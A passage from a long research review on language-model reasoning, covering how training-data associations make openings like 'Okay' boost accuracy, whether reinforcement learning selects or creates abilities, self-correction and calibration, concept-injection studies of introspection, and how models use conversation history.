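Editing the training text raised accuracy by 34.8 points when the reply opened with "Chicken" and by 6.4 points when it opened with "Okay". The 28.4-point difference between these gains is the size of the interaction, since the gains would be about equal if training text and opening had separate effects. When the reply to one algebra problem opened with "Chicken", the model trained on the original text continued with an invented problem about chicken nuggets, while the model trained on the edited text solved the algebra problem correctly.

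"Okay" may have kept its effect because it already helped before mid-training. The edit cut the probability of "Okay" after a blank line from 0.15 to about 0.0000005, but left what followed the word intact.

The third run did change what the model wrote after "Okay". It now wrote a new question instead of solving the one it was given, so accuracy fell to 0.2%, while accuracy after "Chicken" was 40.1%.

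Accuracy with no fixed opening also rose after the first edit, from 13.8% to 23.3%, and the researchers haven't established why. The new association therefore may not account for the whole 34.8-point gain, but subtracting this general rise of 9.5 points still leaves 25.3. The effect was still present after a full mid-training run of 100 billion tokens, when accuracy was 76.9% with "Chicken" and 75.1% with "Okay". In the model with unedited training, accuracy with "Chicken" was 18.2%.

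A similar edit worked on an instruction in the prompt. The researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the 10-billion-token mix and retrained the model.

| Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) | "Think step by step" | "Think duck duck goose" |
|---|---|---|
| Original training text | 12.2 | 6.4 |
| Edited training text | 14.9 | 16.5 |

The interaction is 7.4 points, much smaller than for the openings. All four scores are low, so the nonsense phrase came to work about as well as an instruction that wasn't working well. The experiment also had no run without either phrase, so we can't tell how much each one added.

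Even so, the result suggests that "think step by step" may work partly because of the kind of document the phrase accompanied in training, whatever the words mean. It is unclear how far this extends to more detailed instructions. A model asked to test an answer by a second method might not carry out that specific step if it had only learned to associate such requests with careful-sounding text.

### Where the effect appears and where it doesn't

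The researchers repeated the edits on SmolLM3-3B, a smaller open model. In its published training recipe, reasoning examples make up only 0.55% of the tokens in the final stage, and changing "Okay" to "Chicken" in 1,495 places was enough to have an effect. The researchers then raised the share of reasoning examples to 10% and ran the experiment again.

| Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) | "Okay", original text | "Okay", edited text | "Chicken", original text | "Chicken", edited text | Interaction (points) |
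|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55% reasoning examples | 19.3 | 19.0 | 1.1 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| 10% reasoning examples | 25.1 | 25.9 | 1.4 | 25.8 | 23.6 |

The interaction roughly doubled when the model saw many more examples of the pairing, as expected if the association comes from the data. The text before the word also seems to be part of the trigger. When the researchers made "Okay" introduce questions in SmolLM3's training text, the model scored only 2.4% when the word followed a blank line, but still 25.0% when it followed the marker that opens a block of reasoning, where the word's old use remained.

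Some models didn't respond to the openings. Llama-3.1-8B scored no higher than 2% with any opening the researchers tried, and the scoring software could find no answer in 94% of its unaided replies. It scored 18.7% with four worked examples in the prompt, and adding "Okay" lowered that to 15.3%. The researchers suspect that its training data lacked the right associations, but they couldn't edit the data to test this.

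The opening also does little for models that already reason by default. Olmo-3-7B-Think stayed at about 96%. The post-trained Qwen3-4B rose from 84.2% to 91.7% with its thinking mode off, but didn't change with it on.

### What reinforcement learning changed in Olmo

If an opening can match the effect of reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning may mostly teach a model to write that opening. In Olmo-3-7B, it raised the probability of starting with a blank line and "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65. To test how much this mattered, the researchers let one version of the model start a reply and the other finish it.

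| Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) | Base model finishes | Reinforcement-learned model finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model starts | 41.7 | 43.7 |
| Reinforcement-learned model starts | 77.7 | 75.1 |

On these problems, nearly all of the gain came from the start of the reply. Changing which model started it made a difference of more than 30 points, compared with less than three for changing which model finished it.

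The habit can be tied to a particular prompt. The researchers trained Olmo-3-32B with reinforcement learning under one prompt, and it then scored 89.7% with that prompt. With a different prompt, which asked it to reason step by step and put the answer in a box, its score fell to 54.3%, and checking phrases appeared in 23% of its replies instead of 96%. Starting the reply with a blank line and "Okay" raised the score to 92.4% and the share of replies with checking phrases to 99%. An explicit request for steps had not been enough to bring out the model's training, and someone who tested this model only with the second prompt would have badly underestimated that training.

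### Pass@k and the case for selection

A broader dispute is whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more often. One way to investigate is to give a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model is right on 2% of its attempts at a problem, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

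1 − (1 − 0.02)ᵏ

which is 2% for one attempt and 99.4% for 256. In practice, researchers sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

then average over the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k are wrong. If training only made existing solutions more frequent, pass@1 would rise and pass@256 would not.

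*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths (7 to 32 billion weights), programming (7 and 14 billion) and questions about images (7 billion). The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, the original 32-billion-weight model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The original models also assigned enough probability to the trained models' solutions that they could plausibly have produced them themselves. Distillation from a stronger teacher, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

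With many attempts, a model may also reach a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems in grade-school maths and, leaving aside an ambiguous case, for five of six on the AIME. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in programming, because a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests.

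### Model diffing

Model diffing compares two versions of a model to find out what training changed. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by trying to rebuild a reasoning model's behaviour inside its base model. They used nine pairs of models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and tested them only on maths.

They first used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's chains into 5 to 15 kinds, according to the model's internal state. For each kind they then found a direction, or list of numbers, that pushed the base model towards that kind of reasoning when they added it to the base model's internal state. Finally, they had the base model write answers while the reasoning model read along. Wherever the two models favoured different next tokens, software used the reasoning model's state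 to choose a direction and applied it to the base model. The score for this hybrid is

recovery = (hybrid − base) ÷ (reasoning model − base)

where each term is an accuracy. For the four pairs with reinforcement learning alone, average recovery was 76%. For the four distilled models, the published results average about 8%. (The paper gives 11%, which matches the average if one adds QwQ-32B, a model with both kinds of training.)

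The fairest comparison is between two models trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, which scored about 61% on MATH-500. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 95.8%, and its hybrid scored 81.8%. The model trained by distillation scored 97.5%, but its hybrid scored only 66.4%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while distillation teaches new ones.

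The researchers' controls support the first half of this claim. With random directions, the hybrid did worse than the base model, and with randomly chosen kinds of reasoning it recovered only 20–28% of the gap. The second half is less certain. The researchers acknowledge that low recovery might only mean the method is bad at finding the right directions for distilled models. They also fitted the directions to the reasoning models' next tokens, so some of what the base model could do in the hybrid may have come from the reasoning model.

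### Decisions after the opening

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried the opening on 120 harder problems from AIME. Reinforcement learning had raised Qwen3-4B's score on these problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Starting the base model's replies with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%, which was 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

They then ran the two versions together. The base model wrote the reply, but wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token, the trained model's choice was used. This happened at about 4% of tokens, or some 250 in an average reply, and raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain. Using the base model's own top choice at those points gave only 14.7%, so the benefit came mostly from the trained model's choices and less from avoiding a random pick.

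These choices are hard to imitate with a rule. The trained model wrote "Wait" almost six times per reply, while the base model hardly ever did. When the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at points that looked suitable, its accuracy fell to 4.5%. In the successful replies they examined, three-quarters of the substitutions were ordinary changes of wording. When "Wait" did help, it came at a particular moment, such as just after a total that might have counted some cases twice. A prompt can tell a model to stop and check, but whoever writes the prompt doesn't yet know where the mistake will be.

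The researchers tested openings and "Wait" in detail on only one 4-billion-weight model, although they got similar results from combining models with 3 and 8 billion weights. The benefit of "Alright" is somewhat uncertain, since "Alright, I" brought only 11.6%. The general pattern still fits Olmo's results, where a fixed opening was enough for MATH-500 but not for the AIME.

Like Yue and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that the base model eventually caught up with the trained model, and both solved about 61% of the problems within 256 attempts. But the combined system solved 67.5%. They don't take this as proof of new abilities, since two models together may find solutions that neither finds alone. It does suggest that the trained model had learned more than its own pass@256 shows.

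### When every attempt fails

There is a simple reason why reinforcement learning might struggle to teach anything new. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at each problem and gives each a reward r of 1 or 0. It then scores attempt i by

advantage = (rᵢ − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If 4 attempts out of 16 succeed, each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. (A tiny constant in the formula prevents division by zero.)

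One way around this is to give partial credit. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles about a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. A typical task is to accept only tapes containing the sequence green, green, red, blue, blue. The solution is a short program in a language the researchers invented, so the model could not have seen one before. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

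Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The researchers then rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply, and by the end it solved all of them. Training seems to have done more than make an existing solution more frequent, though the model may have assembled the new skill from ones it already had.

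The recipe failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit rose slightly but complete solutions stayed at zero. In a separate set of tasks involving programs that simulate bouncing balls, skills learned through reinforcement learning carried over to new combinations of familiar features, with success rates of 60–70%, but not to problems that needed a different kind of solution.

Another remedy is to bring in a teacher. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with models of 7 to 8 billion weights on competition maths. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on the teacher's worked solutions to a few of them, and then applied GRPO. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5.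 Because the new reasoning came from the teacher, the result is stronger evidence that examples can extend a model's abilities than that reinforcement learning can create new ones.

### How far the claims reach

| Work | Size of models (billions of weights) | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* | 3–32 for openings, 3 and 7 for data edits | Maths, some programming |
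| Yue and colleagues | 7–32 | Maths, programming, images |
| Venhoff and colleagues | 0.5–32 | Maths |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mainly 4, with checks at 3 and 8 | Competition maths |
| Sun and colleagues | Mainly 4 | Invented programming puzzles |
| Cai and colleagues | 7–8 | Competition maths |

These results make selection the better explanation for ordinary reinforcement learning on maths in models of up to 32 billion weights. They don't show that reinforcement learning can never create abilities, and the factory puzzles are a fairly clear counterexample. Leading commercial models are probably much larger and get far more reinforcement learning, so the balance between selecting and creating abilities may be different for them. All these tasks have answers that a program can check, and none of them tests whether training selects principled moral language in a similar way, as Kasat and colleagues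 suspect.

Pass@k repeats the same prompt, so it can also miss problems that a model could solve with a different one. Qwen3-14B's base model solved 37.9% of the AIME 2024 problems within 16 attempts. With "Alright," in front, it solved 61.5%, about the same as the 57.5% solved by the version trained with reinforcement learning. The original prompt therefore accounted for some of the base model's apparent limit. Similarly, a good hint about strategy might have led to an occasional solution to the factory puzzles before any training.

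## Does self-monitoring depend on the model or on the instructions?

Forcing the Qwen3-4B base model to write "Wait" lowered its accuracy. Stopping to check helps only if the model has some sign of where it went wrong. That sign could come from training, or a prompt might be enough to bring it out.

"Self-monitoring" covers at least three abilities: noticing and repairing one's own errors, estimating how likely an answer is to be right, and describing something inside the network that the text doesn't reveal. One ability can be present without the others, as in a student who knows which exam answers are shaky but can't find the mistake in any of them. People who thought aloud showed more awareness of their own limits than models did, but it's impossible to tell from a written trace whether a model lacks that awareness or just doesn't write it down.

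### Finding one's own errors

In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues asked models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to review their answers to reasoning problems, without telling them whether the answers were right. Accuracy usually fell, because the models often replaced right answers with wrong ones. Some earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on the answer key to decide when to stop revising. Huang's result comes from an older generation of models, and developers have since trained reasoning models with rewards for correct answers, which favour chains of thought that catch mistakes before the final answer.

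*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how well models correct an error in the user's message with how well they correct one in their own reply. A model that corrects only the error in the user's message has a "blind spot", since it is evidently able to fix the error. The benchmark also tests the effect of adding "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

| Average accuracy (%) | Without "Wait" | With "Wait" |
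|---|---|---|
| SCLI5, the simplest set | 50 | 95.7 |
| GSM8K-SC, grade-school maths | 18 | 79.6 |
| PRM800K-SC, harder maths | 20 | 50.4 |

The left-hand column is calculated from the relative gains the paper reports, which are 91.9%, 335.1% and 152.0%. Adding "Wait", with the weights unchanged, brought out a good deal of error correction that the models had not shown by default. But every reply in this test contains an error just before the "Wait", so stopping to check there is always the right decision. In ordinary work most steps are correct, and the model has to decide when to stop and check. Forcing a "Wait" in Qwen3-4B's base model failed under those conditions.

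Prompts can also help a model decide how much to change its answer. *Knowing When to Critique* (Hou, Chang and colleagues, 2025) splits the work into four calls to the same model. One call drafts an answer, one assesses the draft without rewriting it, one criticises the reasoning and one reconciles the results. The assessing call receives the draft as outside text, which may help it avoid the blind spot. This method raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 94.29% to 98.77%. A rival method that combines the views of several simulated experts lowered the score to 85.19%.

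Hou and colleagues argue that indiscriminate criticism makes models abandon sound answers, much as self-review did in 2023. Their method brought even the old GPT-3.5-Turbo to 94.12% on the same test. However, GPT-4o judged those answers, and the scaffold that runs the four calls accounts for some of the result.

### Judging confidence

A model that gets 70 of 100 answers right could be perfectly calibrated by assigning 70% confidence to every answer, but this would not show which 30 were wrong. Useful confidence judgements must match accuracy on average and also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

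*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reviews older work in which both the model and the prompt mattered. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models' answer probabilities were reasonably well calibrated if the prompt presented the options in the right format. Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to express calibrated uncertainty in words, and the skill carried over moderately well to different questions.

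A model can make good confidence judgements without inspecting its own reasoning. In one case study that Lindsey describes, the mechanism that recognised whether a model knew about someone or something seemed to work separately from those that retrieved the facts. Such a model could correctly say that it doesn't know a person without examining what it had retrieved.

### Six states that a prompt can set

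A prompt can also tell a model how capable it is. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, put openings such as "You are a mathematical expert with years of experience" and "You are a small model that often makes mistakes" before the same questions. They did this for six "functional metacognitive states": awareness of being evaluated, self-assessed capability, perceived risk, effort, the expertise of the audience, and how strictly to keep to the task. "Functional" means that the states affect behaviour, without implying consciousness.

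For each state they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal numbers which opening the model had read. The probes' average accuracy was 63% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, 85% at 14 billion and almost 100% at 30 billion, compared with 50% for guessing. They then used the probes to find directions in which to push the models' internal states. Pushing the 14-billion model towards high self-assessed capability raised its accuracy on grade-school maths from 25% to 44%. Pushing the 30-billion model towards less effort shortened its answers by 28%, while accuracy rose from 81% to 88%. The probes easily detected the audience's expertise in the larger Qwen models, but pushing on it did little, so a network can contain information that hardly affects its output.

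These gains may rest on very few questions. All four accuracies match whole numbers of correct answers out of 16, and the paper used 16 questions to test pushing all six states at once. If the single-state tests were equally small, the rise from 25% to 44% was only three more correct answers. The probe accuracies for the 235-billion Qwen3 model and for Llama 4 Scout are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests seven test prompts, although the described method implies 80.

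It is also doubtful that the probes found self-monitoring. The probes still worked on a new set of factual questions, but Li and colleagues put the same openings before those questions, so the probes may just have recognised the openings. A model that has read that it is bad at maths hasn't judged its own ability. To count as a confidence judgement, the internal state would have to follow the model's actual accuracy, even when the prompt describes that accuracy differently.

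### How concept injection works

A chatbot's answers about what is happening inside it prove little, because its training text is full of people describing their inner lives. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) argues that a model explaining how it produced a piece of creative writing isn't introspecting. However, it accepts as a minimal case of introspection a model correctly inferring its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Inferring the temperature doesn't meet that definition if an outsider could make the same guess from the same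 text.

Concept injection avoids much of this difficulty by planting a state that the researcher already knows about. To find the direction for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's internal state at one layer just before it answered "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average state for the same request with other words:

direction = state for "bread" − average state for other words

Next, the researcher tells the model that someone can inject "thoughts" into its network but won't in every trial. While the model reads the question and replies, software pushes its internal state in the direction for "bread", as in the experiments that steered models towards reasoning. The model then has to say whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The model detects nothing if the push is too weak, and if the push is too strong, the concept dominates its reply. A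 strong injection of "dust" made one model claim to see "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust", without mentioning an injected thought.

To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, claim an injection and name the right concept. It also had to make the claim before mentioning the concept. Otherwise, a model could write about bread for no apparent reason, read its own words and conclude that someone must have injected bread.

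False alarms matter because a model that always answers yes would have a perfect detection rate. The proper measure is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, which is how often the model reports an injection on trials without one.

### Success rates by model

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested nine Claude models that were or had been publicly available, using 50 randomly chosen words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. The other seven, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded less often, and their rates didn't closely track their general ability. None of the nine claimed an injection in 100 trials without one. Some versions trained to avoid refusing requests did claim injections that hadn't happened, and no base model detected real injections at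 a higher rate than it reported false ones.

Even the best models therefore usually failed under the best settings, though these Claude models are now well behind the newest ones. The prompt also mattered. When Opus 4.1 was asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

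A more natural experiment tests something closer to finding one's own errors. Lindsey forced a model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually answered that it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread before the forced word, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the word had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to use some record of its earlier state to judge whether a word was its own.

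Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. At the best layer for detection, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%. Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%. Neither model raised a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama).

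### What preference training adds

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, asked which stage of training produces this ability. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 39.5–41.7% of trials that had one and on 42.3% of trials that didn't, so it could not tell them apart. The post-trained version detected fewer low-strength injections but raised no false alarms.

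They then examined Olmo-3.1-32B, whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Reliable detection did not appear after training on examples of good answers, but it did after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. To find out why, they gave the model several kinds of brief further training.

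| Training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate (points) |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |
| DPO with preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Preferred answers alone, as examples | −13.5 |

The contrast between better and worse answers seems to matter, since training on the preferred answers alone didn't help. The subject matter of the pairs made little difference. Training on any one subject area produced some detection, and removing any one area didn't eliminate it. Macar and colleagues don't know why a general preference for better answers would help a model notice a change to its own internal state.

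The paper identifies "gate" features in Gemma that push the answer towards "No". When software injects a concept, earlier features respond to the disturbance and suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes". Resetting the gates to their uninjected levels cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The abstract describes this circuit as absent in base models, but in the detailed results the most important gate showed its typical response in the base model too, though much more weakly.

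Post-training also seems to suppress some of the ability it creates. Many chatbots learn to deny having thoughts or internal states. Removing the direction inside Gemma associated with refusing requests raised detection at low strength from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

### A document that changes the answer

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues kept the weights fixed and varied the prompt. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked the model about it, so the model had to rely on what it had stored from the earlier text. They measured the probability that the next word would be "yes" instead of collecting replies.

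When the prompt only explained the experiment, injecting a concept into the model's activations raised the probability that it would report an injection from 0.2% to 0.3%. A document was then added to the prompt. It explained how information from earlier text travels through a transformer, said it was incorrect to claim that models can't introspect, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the probability rose to 39.9% after an injection, while the false alarm rate rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%.

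Accuracy here is the average probability of a correct answer across the two kinds of trial, and guessing would score 50%. The model with the document scores (39.9 + 99.2) ÷ 2, or about 69.6%. The researchers also ran a smaller version of the test on two larger models.

| Accuracy (%) | No document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55 | 88.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2 | 37.9 |

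The document raised accuracy in both Qwen models and nearly halved it in Llama. This is a large interaction between model and prompt, but nobody yet knows which difference between the models causes it.

The document may help for reasons other than its argument. Every document tested, including one about gardening, raised the larger Qwen model's accuracy to at least 79%. When asked a vaguer question, whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the smaller Qwen model reached 68% accuracy without any document and 84% with meaningless filler text. But that question is easier, because a model could answer it if a concept such as bread were prominent in its internal state, even without detecting that something had put it there.

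### How both findings can hold

Macar and colleagues compared models with different weights, while Pearson-Vogel and colleagues compared different prompts in models that had already been post-trained. The two results are compatible, since preference training could create a usable signal that something has changed, and the prompt could then affect whether that signal reaches the answer.

Measurements inside the network support this account. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which decodes an intermediate layer as if it were the last one, to see which word was most likely at that point. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of the 64-layer model, then dropped steeply in the final two or three. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar late drop in much larger models, on trials where the model ended up denying the injection. In these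 cases, the models seem to have the information for a correct report just before they give the wrong one.

An injection changes the internal state of any network, including a base model. Training probably adds the connection between that change and the model's answer to a question about it. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another kind of self-knowledge, in which leading models had special access to their own tendencies although nobody had explicitly trained them for it.

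The link between the two studies is still partly a guess. Neither team ran a base model through the test with the document, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider the most direct check on whether post-training causes the late drop. Neither team has tested whether Gemma's gates and the fading signal in Qwen are the same mechanism, either.

### Are the reports made up?

The absence of false alarms is good evidence that models don't report injected thoughts merely because the prompt asks for them, since the prompt is the same with or without an injection. Injection could still make a model say yes to everything, so several studies also included questions whose answer is clearly no. In Opus 4.1, injection didn't increase yes answers to unrelated questions. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' main model, it shifted answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 points, but shifted answers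 to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points.

Other models were less reliable. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general bias towards answering "yes" makes this kind of test misleading in small models. Under one strong injection, Lederman and Mahowald's Qwen model answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" more often when asked about an injection in itself, but the same bias may account for part of that rate.

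Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten positions in the text, or at none, and asked the model to pick the position or answer "none" instead of asking a yes-or-no question. Three models with 4 to 12 billion weights picked the right position 44–66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. They correctly answered "none" on 63–89% of trials without an injection. When the researchers injected random disturbances of the same size, the models found the position less often than chance, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the result. But the researchers had kept the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, and the rates would probably be lower for an ordinary selection.

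Models often make up what the injected thought is about. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and then guess. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their model could often pick the concept from a numbered list of nine, so some information about it does survive. They accept that this might show only that the injected state persists, not that the model recognises it.

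In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether models detect changes to their internal states. They added trials with no injection, in which they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both done well on the usual test, often reported an injected thought in these trials. The models still couldn't distinguish the two kinds of trial when "the text was manipulated" was an answer option. They might therefore only detect that something is unusual, whatever its source.

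Singh and colleagues would count a report as introspection in the strong sense only if the model represents its own state and doesn't merely react to it. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too large and pass many of these tests. Lindsey also admits to having no direct evidence of such representations. For a reasoning profile, the weaker ability to react to an internal state without representing it would still be worth having. A warning light that comes on for both a failing engine and bad fuel does monitor the car, even if the driver can't tell from it which problem to fix.

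A model's failure to report an internal state can be as misleading as a made-up report. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a model with an injected "pain" state. The state changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could still read it at the point where the answer formed. Yet the model reported the state no more often than in matched control trials, however researchers asked, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. After training, the same model could name the state without error.

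## What gives a model continuity over time?

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept into a model, then stopped before asking about it. The model could sometimes still report the concept because it had stored information while processing the earlier text. Any kind of continuity requires storage, whether the model is remembering an instruction, keeping to a goal or avoiding a mistake it made last week.

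### Where the past is stored

The most familiar source of continuity is the text in the context window. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the software gives the model the earlier messages along with each new one.

Processing all that text again for every new token would be slow, so transformers also use a key-value cache. For each token, every attention layer computes a key, which later tokens use to judge how relevant that token is, and a value, which is the information they take from it. The software saves both. The space needed for each token is

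bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where heads are parallel parts of the attention mechanism, and the 2 stands for one key and one value. For Llama 3.1 8B, this comes to 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes up about 1.3 gigabytes. The cache normally contains nothing that the model couldn't compute again from the text. The injected concept was an exception, since it altered the stored numbers but not the words.

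Recurrent models such as Mamba keep only their fixed-size memory, instead of a cache that grows with the conversation.

A scaffold can also save notes, files or database entries outside the model and put them into the context window later. Suppose a coding agent wastes an hour on Monday because it ran a project's tests without starting a server first. On Tuesday the user opens a new session. The probability of any reply depends on the weights W and the context C:

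p(reply | W, C)

Monday's conversation changed the model's context but not its weights. If Tuesday's context contains nothing from Monday, the agent is as likely to run the tests before starting the server as if Monday's conversation had never happened. If the scaffold saved the line "start the server before running the tests" and loads it on Tuesday, the agent can avoid the mistake with the same weights.

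### When a task arrives in pieces

Even within one session, a model may not make good use of the facts in its context window. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 tasks into pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time. In one task, Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will say three hours. The right answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour.

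Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces over several messages. When the models got the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the information explains little of the loss. The models mainly became less reliable. Scores in their best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to propose a full solution too early and then rely on it. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, had the same trouble.

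Later models still lose performance in multi-turn conversation, but the size of the loss varies widely. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2's average over four tasks fell from 91.1% to 48.5%. (The paper prints the first figure as 92.7%, but the four task scores average 91.1%.) *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 test of six tasks in which GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. Grok had the highest score with single messages but not the smallest loss, so a more capable model isn't necessarily steadier.

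Some models' performance barely declines in certain settings. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) gave ten models a search tool and questions that required several facts. The average loss was 11.7%, but Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points. Its results did, however, vary more from run to run. In *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests whether assistants use evidence from a user's history, GPT-5's performance was nearly stable across conversation states, while that of open models declined much more.

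### Removing the model's own replies

Li, Li and colleagues replayed 2,973 conversations with the same user messages, but replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", which removed any early answers that might mislead it. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, but scores rose by 22.3 points on calling software functions and fell by 13.3 on writing code. Four of the five models gained on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points. This is another interaction, since the value of the same kind of memory depends on the model and the task.

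A shorter history doesn't seem to explain the gains. In a subset of 264 conversations, replacing the original reply with a single "Acknowledged" raised scores by 6.9 points, and repeating the word to match the reply's length raised them by 6.8.

The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 151 of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements were probably luck, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation, and when they ran 60 of the most influential ones three times, only 43 had the same kind of effect each time. In a smaller test with Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply still raised scores by 8.5 points more than rerunning the conversation unchanged.

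Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied real conversations instead of split tasks. When they replaced each of the assistant's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary, an AI judge often rated the next answer at least as good as one written with the full history. Deleting the whole history clearly made answers worse. In one conversation, the user asked for code that used one method, UMAP, and later asked for another, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting that caused a bug when its old code was in the context, but wrote the new program correctly when the old code was absent.

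About 36% of the later messages in these conversations made sense on their own, which helps explain why the models needed so little history. A full transcript can make a model less faithful to what the user wants, because it preserves the model's guesses along with the facts the user gave.

### Telling a model to wait, or training it to

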